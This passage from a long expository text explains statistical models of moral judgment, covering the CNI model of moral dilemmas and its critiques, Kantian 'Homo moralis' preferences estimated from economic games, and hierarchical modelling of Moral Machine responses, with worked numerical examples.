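| Consequences first | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 44%, 14%, 79%, 49% |
| Norms first | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 44%, 14%, 79%, 49% |

Ada seems more sensitive to norms than to consequences if the model puts consequences first, and the reverse if it puts norms first. Both versions predict exactly the same rates, so we cannot tell the order from answers to these four kinds of dilemma.

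The ranking flips because the second parameter in the tree is a share of what the first leaves over, so the same effect on behaviour gets a larger parameter value when it comes second. Under either order, changing the consequences moved Ada's rate of acting by 30 points and changing the norm moved it by 35. These differences are therefore safer than C and N for comparing the two considerations.

The flip is common in real data. Gawronski and colleagues report estimates under both orders for the 16 groups in the eight 2017 studies. In nine of these groups, N is larger than C with consequences first and smaller with norms first. For the women in the first study, for example, switching from consequences first to norms first raises C from 0.22 to 0.29 and lowers N from 0.33 to 0.25.

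Gawronski and colleagues accept that the order of C and N is arbitrary. They placed C first to match the earlier process dissociation model, and they say that the order describes conditional probabilities rather than which thought comes first. For their purposes, comparisons between groups need to hold when the order changes, and most do. Of 24 comparisons, 21 did not change in statistical significance, and every significant difference kept its direction.

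In one of the exceptions, men and women in the first study differed significantly in C only with norms first. The order can also change which parameter separates two groups more. In the second study, women exceeded men by 0.07 in C and 0.14 in N with consequences first, but by 0.12 in C and 0.09 in N with norms first. A claim that the sexes differ mainly in their sensitivity to norms would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

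C and N are also not weights in the sense used in the earlier sections. The captain's weights on lives and on the rule implied an exchange rate, which predicted how many extra lives would lead her to break the rule. C is the probability that consequences decide the answer, and the equations don't include the number of lives at stake. A respondent with a C of 0.30 therefore has the same predicted rate of acting whether the action saves five people or five hundred.

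### What the model found

The eight studies examined gender, psychopathy, the wording of the question and cognitive load (a second task that occupies the respondent's attention). The table gives results from three of them, starting with the results for consequences.

| Group | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Low cognitive load | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
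| High cognitive load | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Low psychopathy | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| High psychopathy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The psychopathy result shows best why the extra versions help. Studies with ordinary trolley dilemmas had repeatedly found that people with high psychopathy scores give more utilitarian answers, which is odd if such answers express concern for the greater good. The CNI estimates reproduce this pattern, implying that the high-psychopathy group would act in 54% of dilemmas like the trolley problem and the low-psychopathy group in 46%. But if the action breaks a norm and does more harm than good, the figures are 41% and 19%. The high-psychopathy group acted more often because norms had no measurable effect on its answers and consequences had less effect than in the other group.

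Cognitive load also reduces utilitarian answers to ordinary dilemmas, and in 2008 Joshua Greene and colleagues took this as a sign that weighing outcomes requires mental effort. In the CNI study, load had no significant effect on C but raised I, so respondents under load were more inclined to do nothing.

Gawronski and colleagues also tested whether trolley answers reflect all three parameters. Using data from four later studies, they estimated C, N and I from half of each participant's dilemmas and used them to predict the person's answers to trolley-like dilemmas in the other half. Higher N went with fewer utilitarian answers in all eight analyses, higher C with more in seven, and higher I with fewer in four. Together the parameters explained 16% to 27% of the variation between people. This supports the claim that a trolley score combines several parameters, though most of the variation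 remains unexplained.

### Do respondents see the dilemmas as intended?

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have criticised the model in two articles, based largely on answers to the congruent dilemmas. In the first 2017 study, participants accepted the action 29% of the time when both the norm and the consequences opposed it, and rejected it 32% of the time when both supported it. Baron and Goodwin call such answers "perverse". Under the model, perverse answers can come only from the third step, so the sum of the two rates, 61%, is the share of answers that neither consequences nor norms decided. A share that high is hard to believe if participants understood the dilemmas and agreed with the researchers about them.

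Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people a mixture of old and new dilemmas. After each choice, they asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. For the two dilemmas from the 2017 set, between 26% and 40% of answers were perverse by the researchers' classification. When Baron and Goodwin used each participant's own judgments instead, between 4% and 9% of answers to those dilemmas were perverse. A second experiment with another 100 people gave similar results.

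The participants' comments show how this disagreement could arise. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to pay a ransom to guerrillas who will otherwise behead a journalist. The researchers assumed that a norm demands saving the journalist, but some participants believed that nobody should ever pay ransoms. In another dilemma, the choice is whether to give a patient a drug that will kill her but stop a virus from spreading. Some participants proposed quarantine instead.

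Misreading the dilemmas probably explains only some of the perverse answers. Participants who answered quickly gave more of them, which suggests carelessness. Participants also seem to have adjusted their judgments to suit their choices. In the second experiment, their views of the norm and of the consequences tended to favour the same option, even in dilemmas that the researchers had designed to make the two conflict. Such adjustments would make answers look less perverse by the participants' own standards, so the drop to single figures probably overstates how many people disagreed with the researchers before choosing.

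Baron and Goodwin also doubt that anyone can reverse a norm cleanly. They expect the norm against killing someone to be much stronger than the norm that demands stopping a colleague from killing. Stopping a colleague also has consequences of its own, such as resentment or retaliation. They regard a preference for inaction as a deontological principle, close to the medical maxim "first, do no harm", rather than a rival explanation for deontological answers.

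Gawronski and colleagues concede part of this last point, agreeing that the I parameter may reflect an aversion to causing harm as well as a general habit of doing nothing. They also say that if norms that forbid actions are stronger than norms that demand them, the asymmetry will appear in I. That makes I hard to interpret, because a high value could come from a dislike of acting or from a strong norm against harmful acts.

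Earlier experiments suggest that dislike of acting only partly explains people's answers to moral dilemmas. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Baron found that many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many children as the disease. Opposition fell sharply when the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease could have killed anyway. Vaccinating was an action in both cases, so a general preference for inaction can't explain the difference.

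On the disputed norms, Gawronski and colleagues reply that participants need only answer as if they accepted the intended norm, whatever they consciously think. As evidence, they note that the model's predictions differed significantly from the data in only two of 23 published studies, and that N was above zero in every study, with the high-psychopathy group as the only exception. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the fit test checks only one restriction in each group, and N can be above zero on average even if a sizeable minority reads the norms differently.

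### Differences between dilemmas

A pooled estimate can also hide the influence of a single dilemma. Baron and Goodwin report that much of the apparent effect of cognitive load came from one item. In reply, Gawronski and colleagues analysed the six dilemmas separately. The ransom dilemma had failed as a test of norms, because changing the norm made no significant difference to the answers in six of the eight studies and moved them in the wrong direction in the other two. Gawronski and colleagues recommend dropping this dilemma.

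They judge the other five generally sound and say that the consequences affected answers to every dilemma. But the evidence is uneven. In a dilemma about killing a patient for his organs, consequences had no significant effect in four of the eight studies.

Without the ransom dilemma, 23 of the 24 group comparisons led to the same conclusion about significance. The parameters changed more; for example, N for men in the first study rose from 0.15 to 0.23. The level of N therefore depends on which dilemmas a study includes, and researchers can compare its values across two studies only if both used the same set.

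Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a second article also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, accept that the model fits fairly well and that the new analysis answers much of their complaint about inconsistency between dilemmas, but maintain that a model can fit well and still give wrong parameters. To show how much the results depend on perverse answers, they describe a dilemma in which few such answers are likely. A health provider can give all its members a test that will save 1,000 lives, or give half of them a better test that will save 1,100. The first option treats members equally, while the second saves more lives. Either can be the existing plan, so a researcher can make the same norm favour action or inaction without adding a colleague for the decision-maker to overrule.

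Suppose respondents base half their answers on equal treatment and half on lives saved, and give no perverse answers. The four rates of acting are then 50%, 0%, 100% and 50%. The CNI equations give a C of 0.5 and an N of 1, and putting norms first gives a C of 1 and an N of 0.5. Neither pair reflects the even split. There is no estimate of I, because nobody reaches the third step. In Baron and Goodwin's experiment with cases like this, perverse answers largely disappeared. The model therefore works best when many respondents give perverse answers, which a clear dilemma would rule out.

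### Testing whether the parameters stay constant

An assumption of invariance underlies the dispute about the strength of norms. The model uses one C for all four versions and one N for both kinds of norm, but its usual fit test cannot check whether N is the same for both kinds. Suppose a respondent has a C of 0.30 and an I of 0.60, like Ada, but the norm determines her answer with probability 0.42 when it forbids acting and 0.58 when it demands it. Her rates of acting would be 46%, 16%, 82% and 52%. The consequences make a difference of 30 points under both norms, so the standard model fits perfectly. It returns a single N of 0.52 and an I of 0.52. This estimate of I shows almost none of her clear preference for inaction, and the researcher cannot detect the error from the fit.

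Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the assumption in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. In their extended model, people can skip only at the third step, when neither consequences nor norms have determined their answer, so the skip rate reflects how often they get that far. If the respondent in the example skipped 20% of the time on reaching the third step, she would skip about 8% of dilemmas in which the norm forbids acting and 6% of those in which it requires acting. The difference would show that the two kinds of norm don't influence her equally. Three possible answers in each of four versions give eight free proportions, enough to estimate four values of C, two of N, one of I and one for skipping.

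Their first experiment had 486 participants, each of whom judged 40 dilemmas. N was 0.16 higher when the norm required action than when it prohibited action, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.27. N was therefore not invariant, but the difference was in the opposite direction from the one Baron and Goodwin predicted. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that people take a question about whether to stop someone's plan as a hint that the plan is wrong. C varied too, and was close to zero when the norm required action but inaction had better consequences. To follow the consequences in that version, participants had to say that it was unacceptable to block an action, and the double negative may have confused them.

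The extended model predicted answers better than a version that kept C and N constant, by more than five standard errors. A second experiment with 1,040 participants gave the same result. It also tested the assumption that skipping is separate from sensitivity to consequences and norms. One group read that people typically skip at most 10% of dilemmas, and the other read that they skip at least 25%. The first group skipped 4% of dilemmas and the second skipped 13%. Only the skipping parameter differed credibly between the groups, as expected if the assumption holds.

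In this data set, the violations do little damage to earlier findings. The standard and extended versions gave roughly similar averages and similar correlations with psychopathy and gender. But Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer point out that the two versions may differ more in other data sets, and that researchers can't tell unless they offer the skip option. They recommend the eight-parameter version for future work. Their results also change how the gender differences are interpreted. Men had higher psychopathy scores on average, and once the analysis controlled for these scores, gender was no longer linked to C, N or I.

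### Scoring individuals

Most estimates so far describe groups. The original test has 24 dilemmas, so each person answers only six of each kind, and a single answer changes a rate by 17 percentage points. For someone with Ada's parameters, the standard error of C would be about 0.18, more than half the size of C itself. A later version with 48 dilemmas lowers it to about 0.13. Gawronski and colleagues report that even in this version, scores from two halves of the test agreed only moderately for C and N (reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.67) and poorly for I (0.35).

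Another approach is to keep the test short but score it better. *Scoring Individual Moral Inclination for the CNI Test* (Chen, Lugu and colleagues, 2024) applies item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests. It keeps the tree's three steps but gives each person a score for every step and each dilemma its own location, which is like the difficulty of a question in a school test. The chance that a step decides the answer depends on the difference between the person's score and the dilemma's location, through a logistic curve like the one in the captain's choice rule. The method can therefore allow for dilemmas in which most people follow the norm, whereas the original model treats all dilemmas of one kind alike.

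Chen and colleagues tested it on 161 people's answers to 24 dilemmas. Its scores correlated with those from the original model at 0.85 for C, 0.83 for N and 0.50 for I. People with higher psychopathy scored lower on all three, most clearly on N, where the correlation was −0.56. I is again the least reliable score, so comparisons of two people's preference for inaction are less trustworthy than comparisons of their C or N.

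Chen and colleagues also claim that only the consequences-first tree fits the data, which would settle the question of order. The two trees need not fit equally well once every person and dilemma has separate parameters, but the reported gap is implausibly large. On a measure of predictive accuracy where values closer to zero are better, the consequences-first tree scored −1,652 and the norms-first tree −3,894. Giving every answer a 50% chance would have scored about −2,678. A model with this many adjustable parameters should not score below that, so the gap more likely reflects a fault in how Chen and colleagues set up or estimated the norms-first tree than how people make moral judgments.

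## Separating duty from altruism in games with real payoffs

The respondents who judged the torture and trolley dilemmas had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. Economists study duty with games played for money, but a gift in a dictator game can come from altruism or from a belief that everyone in the giver's position ought to give.

### Homo moralis

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied which preferences would last in a population where those that earn higher payoffs spread. They proved that when people cannot see each other's preferences, a mixture of selfishness and one kind of morality is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare rival preferences do not take over. The moral part of the mixture favours whatever would earn the agent the most if everyone else did the same. They call people with this mixture *Homo moralis*. The proof concerns an idealised population,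 so it gives economists a reason to look for the moral motive but does not show that real people have it.

Van Leeuwen and Alger looked for it with a utility function of four terms:

utility = (1 − k) × own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead + k × own payoff if both players used one's own strategy

The Kantian weight, k, is 0 for someone who never considers what she would earn if everyone used her strategy, and 1 for someone who considers only that when weighing her own payoff. The penalties α and β come from Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, but either can be negative here.

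The fourth and last term does not require the player to believe anything false. A player with a high k can be certain that the other player will cheat her. That expectation enters the first three terms, while the fourth describes a hypothetical game in which both players follow her strategy.

### Why dictator games cannot separate the two motives

Suppose two players toss a coin for $10. The winner may give any part of it to the other, and the experimenter doubles the gift. Each player decides before the toss how much she would give if she won. The toss matters because the Kantian term only makes sense if both players could use the same strategy.

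Call one player's planned gift x and the other's y. Averaged over the toss, the first player earns half of (10 − x + 2y), and the other earns half of (10 − y + 2x). If both planned to give x, each would earn half of (10 − x + 2x). Now raise x by a dollar and leave out the halves, which don't affect the comparison:

- An altruist pays $1 to give the other player $2. The threshold for her weight w is cost / (benefit + cost), as before, so she gives if w is above 1/3.
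- A player with Kantian weight k and no other concern loses a dollar in the real game and in the hypothetical one, which costs her (1 − k) + k = 1. In the hypothetical game she also receives $2 when she loses the toss, which adds 2k. She gives if k is above 1/2.

Each dollar has the same effect, so both players give either everything or nothing. If a participant gives all $10, a researcher can conclude that her altruism weight is above 1/3 or that her Kantian weight is above 1/2, but cannot tell which.

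Changing the multiplier doesn't help. If the experimenter multiplies gifts by m, the altruist gives when w/(1 − w) is above 1/m, and the Kantian gives when k is above 1/m. An altruist with w = 0.4 therefore behaves exactly like a Kantian with k = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, since both give whenever the multiplier is above 1.5. Every altruism weight up to 0.5 has a Kantian counterpart, so no number of dictator games would separate the two motives.

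### How sequential games separate them

Van Leeuwen and Alger used games in which the other player's plan, y, stays in the calculation, unlike in the two calculations above. In their trust game, the first player chooses whether to invest. If she doesn't, both players get 30 points. If she does, the second player can give back, so that both get R points, or keep the investment, which leaves 10 points for the first player and 90 for the second. Each participant has an equal chance of either role and says in advance what she would do in each.

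Suppose a participant has a k of 0.25, doesn't mind being behind, and is sure that the other player would keep the investment, although she would give it back herself. Investing lowers her payoff as first player from 30 to 10. She has that role half the time, so her average loss is 10 points. But if both players followed her strategy, investing would raise her payoff from 30 to R.

| R | Change in actual payoff | Change if both used her strategy | Change in utility |
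|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | +20 | 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 20 = −2.5 |
| 70 | −10 | +40 | 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 40 = +2.5 |

She invests when R is 70 and declines when it is 50. An altruist with the same belief compares 30 points each with 10 for herself and 90 for the other player. The altruist never expects anyone to receive R, so changing it cannot affect whether she invests. It also cannot affect the choice of someone who dislikes inequality or who rewards and punishes the other player's behaviour.

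The comparison works only if the researcher knows what the participant expects. In the two games with these payoffs, 18% of participants invested when R was 50 and 46% did when it was 70. But their average estimate of the chance that the other player would give back also rose, from 19% to 31%. The larger R also lowers the chance of getting R above which a selfish participant gains on average by investing, from 50% to 33%. Much of the increase in investment could therefore come from self-interest. To control for this, van Leeuwen and Alger asked participants what they expected at every point in every game and paid them for accuracy.

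### Fitting the four-term function

In the experiment, 136 participants at Tilburg University played 18 games: six trust games, six sequential prisoner's dilemmas and six ultimatum games. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the second player saw whether the first had cooperated before deciding whether to cooperate. In the ultimatum games, the first player proposed either an even split of 100 points or an uneven one, and the second could reject an uneven proposal, which left both with 10 points. The experimenters paid each participant for her choices in one randomly drawn game and for her stated beliefs in another, so that she could not hedge between the two. Participants earned €18.80 on average.

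Van Leeuwen and Alger used the logit rule to fit three preference weights (α, β and k) and a precision parameter to each participant's choices. For 24 people, at least one weight was above 2 or below −2, which suggests that the formula did not describe their choices. The main analysis excludes them. Among the other 112, the median was 0.11 for α, 0.18 for β and 0.10 for k. Individual values of k ranged from −0.16 to 0.72.

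A k of 0.10 is small but can change a decision. In the trust game with an R of 70, a participant with the median value of all three weights would invest if she thought the other player was more than about 33% likely to give back. Without the Kantian weight, she would invest only if she thought the likelihood was above 42%.

The researchers also fitted finite mixtures, which describe the participants as a few types:

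| Number of types | Share of participants | α | β | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

One statistical criterion favours two types and another favours three. Every type has a positive Kantian weight, and the types differ mainly in how much they mind being ahead. This difference greatly affects behaviour. In the two-type model, participants of the smaller type chose to defect in every situation in 84% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 40% for the larger type, although both types have the same Kantian weight (k = 0.10).

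The estimates depend on how the model treats risk. The figures above assume risk-neutral participants, but 83% made risk-averse choices in a separate lottery task. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed risk aversion instead, the model fitted better and k rose to about 0.2. The smaller of the two types now had a β of −0.29, meaning its members enjoy being ahead. β falls because risk aversion explains some choices that the risk-neutral model attributes to a dislike of being ahead. For example, an even split in an ultimatum game is fair, but a cautious player may choose it because the other player cannot reject it.

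In their 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger used the risk-averse version for their main results and described the second type as spiteful. Their 2024 article instead describes types that combine a Kantian concern with a dislike of being behind, of being ahead, or of both. Both versions have a positive k, but whether over a third of participants are spiteful depends on the assumption about risk.

Participants' beliefs about other players matter just as much. Van Leeuwen and Alger repeated the analysis, replacing each participant's stated beliefs with the actual frequencies of other players' choices. The smaller type's Kantian weight, k, rose to 0.49, and individual estimates of k correlated at only 0.22 with the original ones. The model also fitted worse, which supports using stated beliefs. But an individual's k is clearly less certain than the group average.

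### How much the Kantian weight improves predictions

To test the weights on new choices, van Leeuwen and Alger fitted each participant's model to 17 games and used it to predict their complete strategy in the eighteenth. Random guessing would be right 21% of the time.

| Terms in the utility function | Correct, risk-neutral | Correct, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 48.8% | 49.8% |
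| With α and β | 55.2% | 55.1% |
| With α, β and k | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| With α, β and reciprocity | 59.1% | 57.5% |
| With α, β, k and reciprocity | 58.8% | 58.2% |

Adding k to α and β improves the predictions by 0.3 percentage points in the main analysis and by 2.1 points with risk aversion. Adding two parameters for reciprocity, which change α and β according to how the first player behaved, improves them more in both cases. When the researchers chose the best model for each participant, with a penalty for extra parameters, that model included k for 21 of the 112 participants and β for 77. The table of types, by contrast, makes everyone seem partly Kantian.

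The two results are compatible. Pooling the choices of more than a hundred people makes it possible to detect a small average weight on the Kantian term, but 18 games are too few to establish a weight that small for one person. Such a small weight will also rarely change which strategy scores highest. There is therefore good evidence that a Kantian term helps describe the group, but weak evidence that it helps predict a particular person's choices.

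Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, use the same data to study why people reject money in ultimatum games. They identify two types of people who both reject positive offers but behave differently in dictator games. So even a refusal that costs a player money does not reveal her motive unless the researcher also knows how she behaves in other games.

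### Six utility functions compared on one game

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners’ dilemma*, had earlier tested Kantian preferences as an alternative to other motives rather than an addition to them. Ninety-six students in Zürich played one sequential prisoner's dilemma, again choosing for both roles and stating their beliefs. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5.

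The researchers counted how many students' choices each of six utility functions could explain, given the students' own beliefs. They let each function's parameters differ between groups of students who had made different choices.

| Utility function | Free parameters | Students explained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% |
| Charness–Rabin without reciprocity | 2 | 82% |
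| Charness–Rabin with reciprocity | 3 | 83% |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 83% |

*Homo moralis* matches the best of the other models with fewer parameters. But a model can score well on these percentages just by allowing more choices. A model in which players are indifferent between all outcomes would explain 100% of the students, because it allows any choice, but it would predict nothing. Miettinen and colleagues therefore also used a score that subtracts the share of possible behaviour that a model allows, along with conventional likelihoods. In eight such comparisons, the two Charness–Rabin models were among the best, though *Homo moralis* or inequity aversion beat them in some.

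The Kantian weight that this game requires is also much larger than van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates. Take a student who cooperates as first player and returns cooperation as second player. If she defected against cooperators, she would earn 20 points more each time she met one. If both players used her strategy, she would average 30 points by returning cooperation and 27.5 by defecting against it, so the Kantian term gives her only a slight reason to cooperate. In the experiment, 56% of first players cooperated. If she expects that rate and has no other motive, she needs a Kantian weight k of at least 0.69 to return cooperation.

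About a third of the students made exactly these choices. A model that explains the choices by a Kantian motive alone has to treat these students as very Kantian, whereas van Leeuwen and Alger's function can explain most of the same behaviour by a dislike of being ahead. The two experiments together suggest that the Kantian weight is large if no other motive in the model can explain cooperation, and small if other motives can.

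The Zürich data also show why researchers need to ask participants about their beliefs. Students who returned cooperation expected 67% of others to do so, while students who always defected expected 35%. The true rate was 47%. A researcher who assumed that everyone knew the true rate would mistake some of the effect of this optimism for morality.

### Varying the chance that a choice takes effect

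In *Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022), Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger instead vary the probability that a participant's decision takes effect, without involving a second player's strategy. If the decision doesn't take effect, she cannot influence what happens.

Suppose a participant can keep some money or donate it. The outcome of keeping it gives her 4 more units of utility than the outcome of donating it. If she also feels a duty to donate, choosing to keep the money lowers her utility by 1 unit, whether or not the choice takes effect. The table shows the advantage of keeping the money for three kinds of participant.

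| Chance that the choice takes effect | Outcome only | Duty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| 50% | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 10% | +0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |

Someone who cares only about the outcome always keeps the money, and someone who cares only about duty always donates. The participant with both motives keeps it when her choice is likely to count and donates when it probably won't, because doing her duty then costs her little. She switches when the probability that her choice counts is 1/4, the ratio of the strength of her duty motive to that of her interest in the outcome. Switching is evidence of mixed motives, but a constant choice fits either pure motive.

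This reasoning assumes that someone who prefers one outcome to another for certain also prefers a 60% chance of the first to a 60% chance of the second, if the remaining 40% is the same in both cases. A participant who cares about equal chances can violate this assumption. Suppose she has $20 to divide with a stranger and keeps all of it if her decision doesn't take effect. To make their expected payoffs equal, she gives $10 when her choice is certain to count but $16.67 when it has a 60% chance of counting. Her gift rises as the probability falls, even though she has no sense of duty separate from the payoffs. Van Leeuwen and Alger avoid this complication by using a function in which people dislike inequality in what each player finally receives.

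Noisy choices can cause a similar confusion. With a precision of 1, the participant in the "outcome only" column would donate 2% of the time when her choice was certain to count and 40% of the time when it had a 10% chance of counting, because the utility difference is smaller. But noise alone cannot push her past 50%, so it cannot explain why a participant would mostly keep the money at high probabilities and mostly donate at low ones.

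An experiment with another purpose provides a little evidence on such changes. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* reversed 40% of participants' choices about sharing money so that their partners could not tell what they had chosen. In a pilot with 17 people, choices did not differ significantly between a 60% and a 90% chance of taking effect. A mixed motive could have led to different choices, but the pilot was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

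### Duties that the Kantian weight leaves out

Kant's test, as Miettinen and colleagues quote it, is whether one could will that a maxim become a universal law. The *Homo moralis* model uses a narrower criterion, which is how much money the agent would make if everyone followed the maxim. This criterion can conflict with ordinary ideas of duty.

In one of van Leeuwen and Alger's prisoner's dilemmas, two cooperators earn 45 points each, while a defector and a cooperator earn 90 and 10, an average of 50. A player with a weight k of 0.2 on the Kantian term and no other concern defects against a partner who has cooperated and cooperates with one who has defected, because this strategy would earn the most on average if both players used it. The Kantian term also gives no weight to fairness in the ultimatum games, because an 85–15 split that both players would accept gives each an average of 50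 points over the two roles, the same as an even split.

Promises, prohibitions and rights do not appear in the function. If the second player in a trust game promises to return the investment, the promise may change what the first player expects, but it changes none of the payoffs, so under the function the second player has no new reason to return it. The function also treats taking a stranger's wages the same as taking a windfall if the amounts are equal. A participant who keeps promises at a cost to herself would therefore look altruistic, averse to being ahead or Kantian, depending on which weights best fit her choices.

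Varying the probability that a choice takes effect could detect a duty to keep promises, because such a duty may apply even if the choice has no effect. But it would not detect *Homo moralis* preferences. If every player's choice had only a 10% chance of taking effect, both the actual and the universalized gains would shrink to a tenth, leaving the balance between them unchanged. The two methods therefore measure different things, and a participant could show a sense of duty on one but not the other.

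The Kantian weight also applies only when either player could have been in the other's position. Van Leeuwen and Alger created this symmetry by assigning roles at random, and they note that earlier research found people more generous when they did not know which role they would have. They leave it to future work to define a similar weight for lasting differences in position, such as between employer and employee.

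## Fitting one person from few answers, and fitting a group

Many studies collect only a dozen or so answers from each person, which is usually too few to fit that person's weights reliably. Suppose the coastguard captain faces her dilemma 12 times, always with two extra lives against one broken rule, and breaks the rule eight times. With precision and the weight on lives held at 1, the best estimate of her rule weight is 1.3, as it was after three choices. The standard error, or typical size of the error in an estimate, is 0.6, so any weight between about 0.1 and 2.5 is compatible with her answers. If she broke the rule all 12 times, there would be no best estimate, because lowering the rule weight further would always make her answers more probable.

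More features make the problem worse, because a model with 18 weights can usually fit eight answers perfectly with infinitely many different sets of weights. Researchers choose among these sets using what they know about other people.

### Borrowing from the group

Suppose a participant's answers, taken alone, give an altruism weight of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. A weight of 1.0 would mean that she cares only about the other person. In her group, the weights average 0.4 and have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2, so a person like that would be very rare. Partial pooling combines the two pieces of information, giving more influence to the more certain one:

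share given to her own estimate = spread² / (spread² + standard error²) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31

combined estimate = 0.4 + 0.31 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.58

The share depends on how much she has answered and on how varied the group is.

| Spread of the group | Standard error of her own estimate | Share given to her own estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 31% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 (four times as many answers) | 64% | 0.78 |
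| 0.4 | 0.30 | 64% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.46 |

With the figures in the first row, a researcher who used only each person's own answers would typically be wrong by 0.30. Giving everyone the group average would reduce the error to 0.20, and partial pooling would reduce it to 0.17. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the group average, and a person's own few answers add a little more.

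Partial pooling makes estimates worse for unusual people. If the participant's true weight is 1.0, the combined estimate will usually be far too low. In a normally distributed group, about 4% of people are far enough from the average that their own answers alone would give a better estimate.

A hierarchical model estimates the group's average and spread together with the individual weights, using everyone's answers. To estimate the spread, it has to separate real differences between people from noise. If the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.36 and each has a standard error of 0.30, noise accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.13. The remaining 0.04 corresponds to a real standard deviation of 0.2 between people.

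### The Moral Machine and its averages

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma involves a self-driving car that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. A session has 13 dilemmas. The website varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
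- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or elderly people
- people crossing legally or illegally
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE is how much the probability of choosing an option changes when one of its features changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The AMCE for age was 0.49, meaning that respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. When the car can spare only the young or the old, this corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak.

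Unlike a weight, an AMCE depends on which dilemmas the experimenter includes. Suppose being young adds 1 to an option's utility and precision is 1. If everything else is balanced, this raises the chance of sparing that side from 50% to 73%, a change of 23 points. If the other features already favour that side by 3, it raises the chance from 95% to 98%, a change of 3 points. The AMCE averages these changes, so including more dilemmas of the second kind lowers it, even if the weight stays the same.

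An AMCE also doesn't show how much people agree. The age effect of 0.49 could arise if everyone spared the young in three dilemmas out of four, or if three-quarters of people always spared the young and the rest always spared the old.

Awad and colleagues looked for disagreement among the 492,921 respondents who had answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1 or reversed its direction. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly. This is good evidence that these characteristics don't divide people into opposing camps, though it doesn't rule out camps that each include people of every age, income and religion.

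The researchers also grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their nine effects. These included a Western cluster with North America and much of Europe, and an Eastern one with Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that people appeared to want lives treated unequally because they had to choose between two groups, but the data are still useful for testing methods of fitting models to individuals.

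### A hierarchical model of moral choices

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of weights before fitting them to each person's answers in these data. The dilemmas contain 20 kinds of character and several circumstances, such as crossing on a red light, which together give 24 counts for each option. Kim and colleagues recoded the characters into abstract features, which reduced the 24 counts to 18 and meant that an answer about old men also told them something about old women.

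Each person then has 18 weights, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution for the group. As in the partial pooling example, this distribution has an average and a spread for every feature. It also has a correlation for every pair of features. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too. Suppose the two weights have the same spread, 0.2, and a correlation of 0.8. If a respondent's weight on infants is 0.3 above the group's average, the best guess for her weight on pregnancy is 0.24 above its average, even if she has never seen a pregnant character. The uncertainty about that weight falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

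To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed a session. For samples of 4 to 128 people, they fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 original counts | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everyone |
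| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | Separate for each person, with nothing shared |
| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | Separate for each person, drawn from a group |

As the sample grew, predictions improved for the hierarchical model and for the two benchmarks that use one set of weights for everyone. Benchmark 3 didn't improve, because it estimates each person's weights only from that person's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over benchmark 3 to its use of information from the group, and its advantage over benchmark 2 to individual weights. But individual weights may not explain all of the advantage over benchmark 2, because the hierarchical model also uses correlations between weights and benchmark 2 doesn't.

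The test treated each random sample as a single group, so it shows that knowing about other users of the site helps, but not whether knowing a person's country would help more. Kim and colleagues did fit a national group separately, using 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents, and found that inferred weights differed between individuals in the group.

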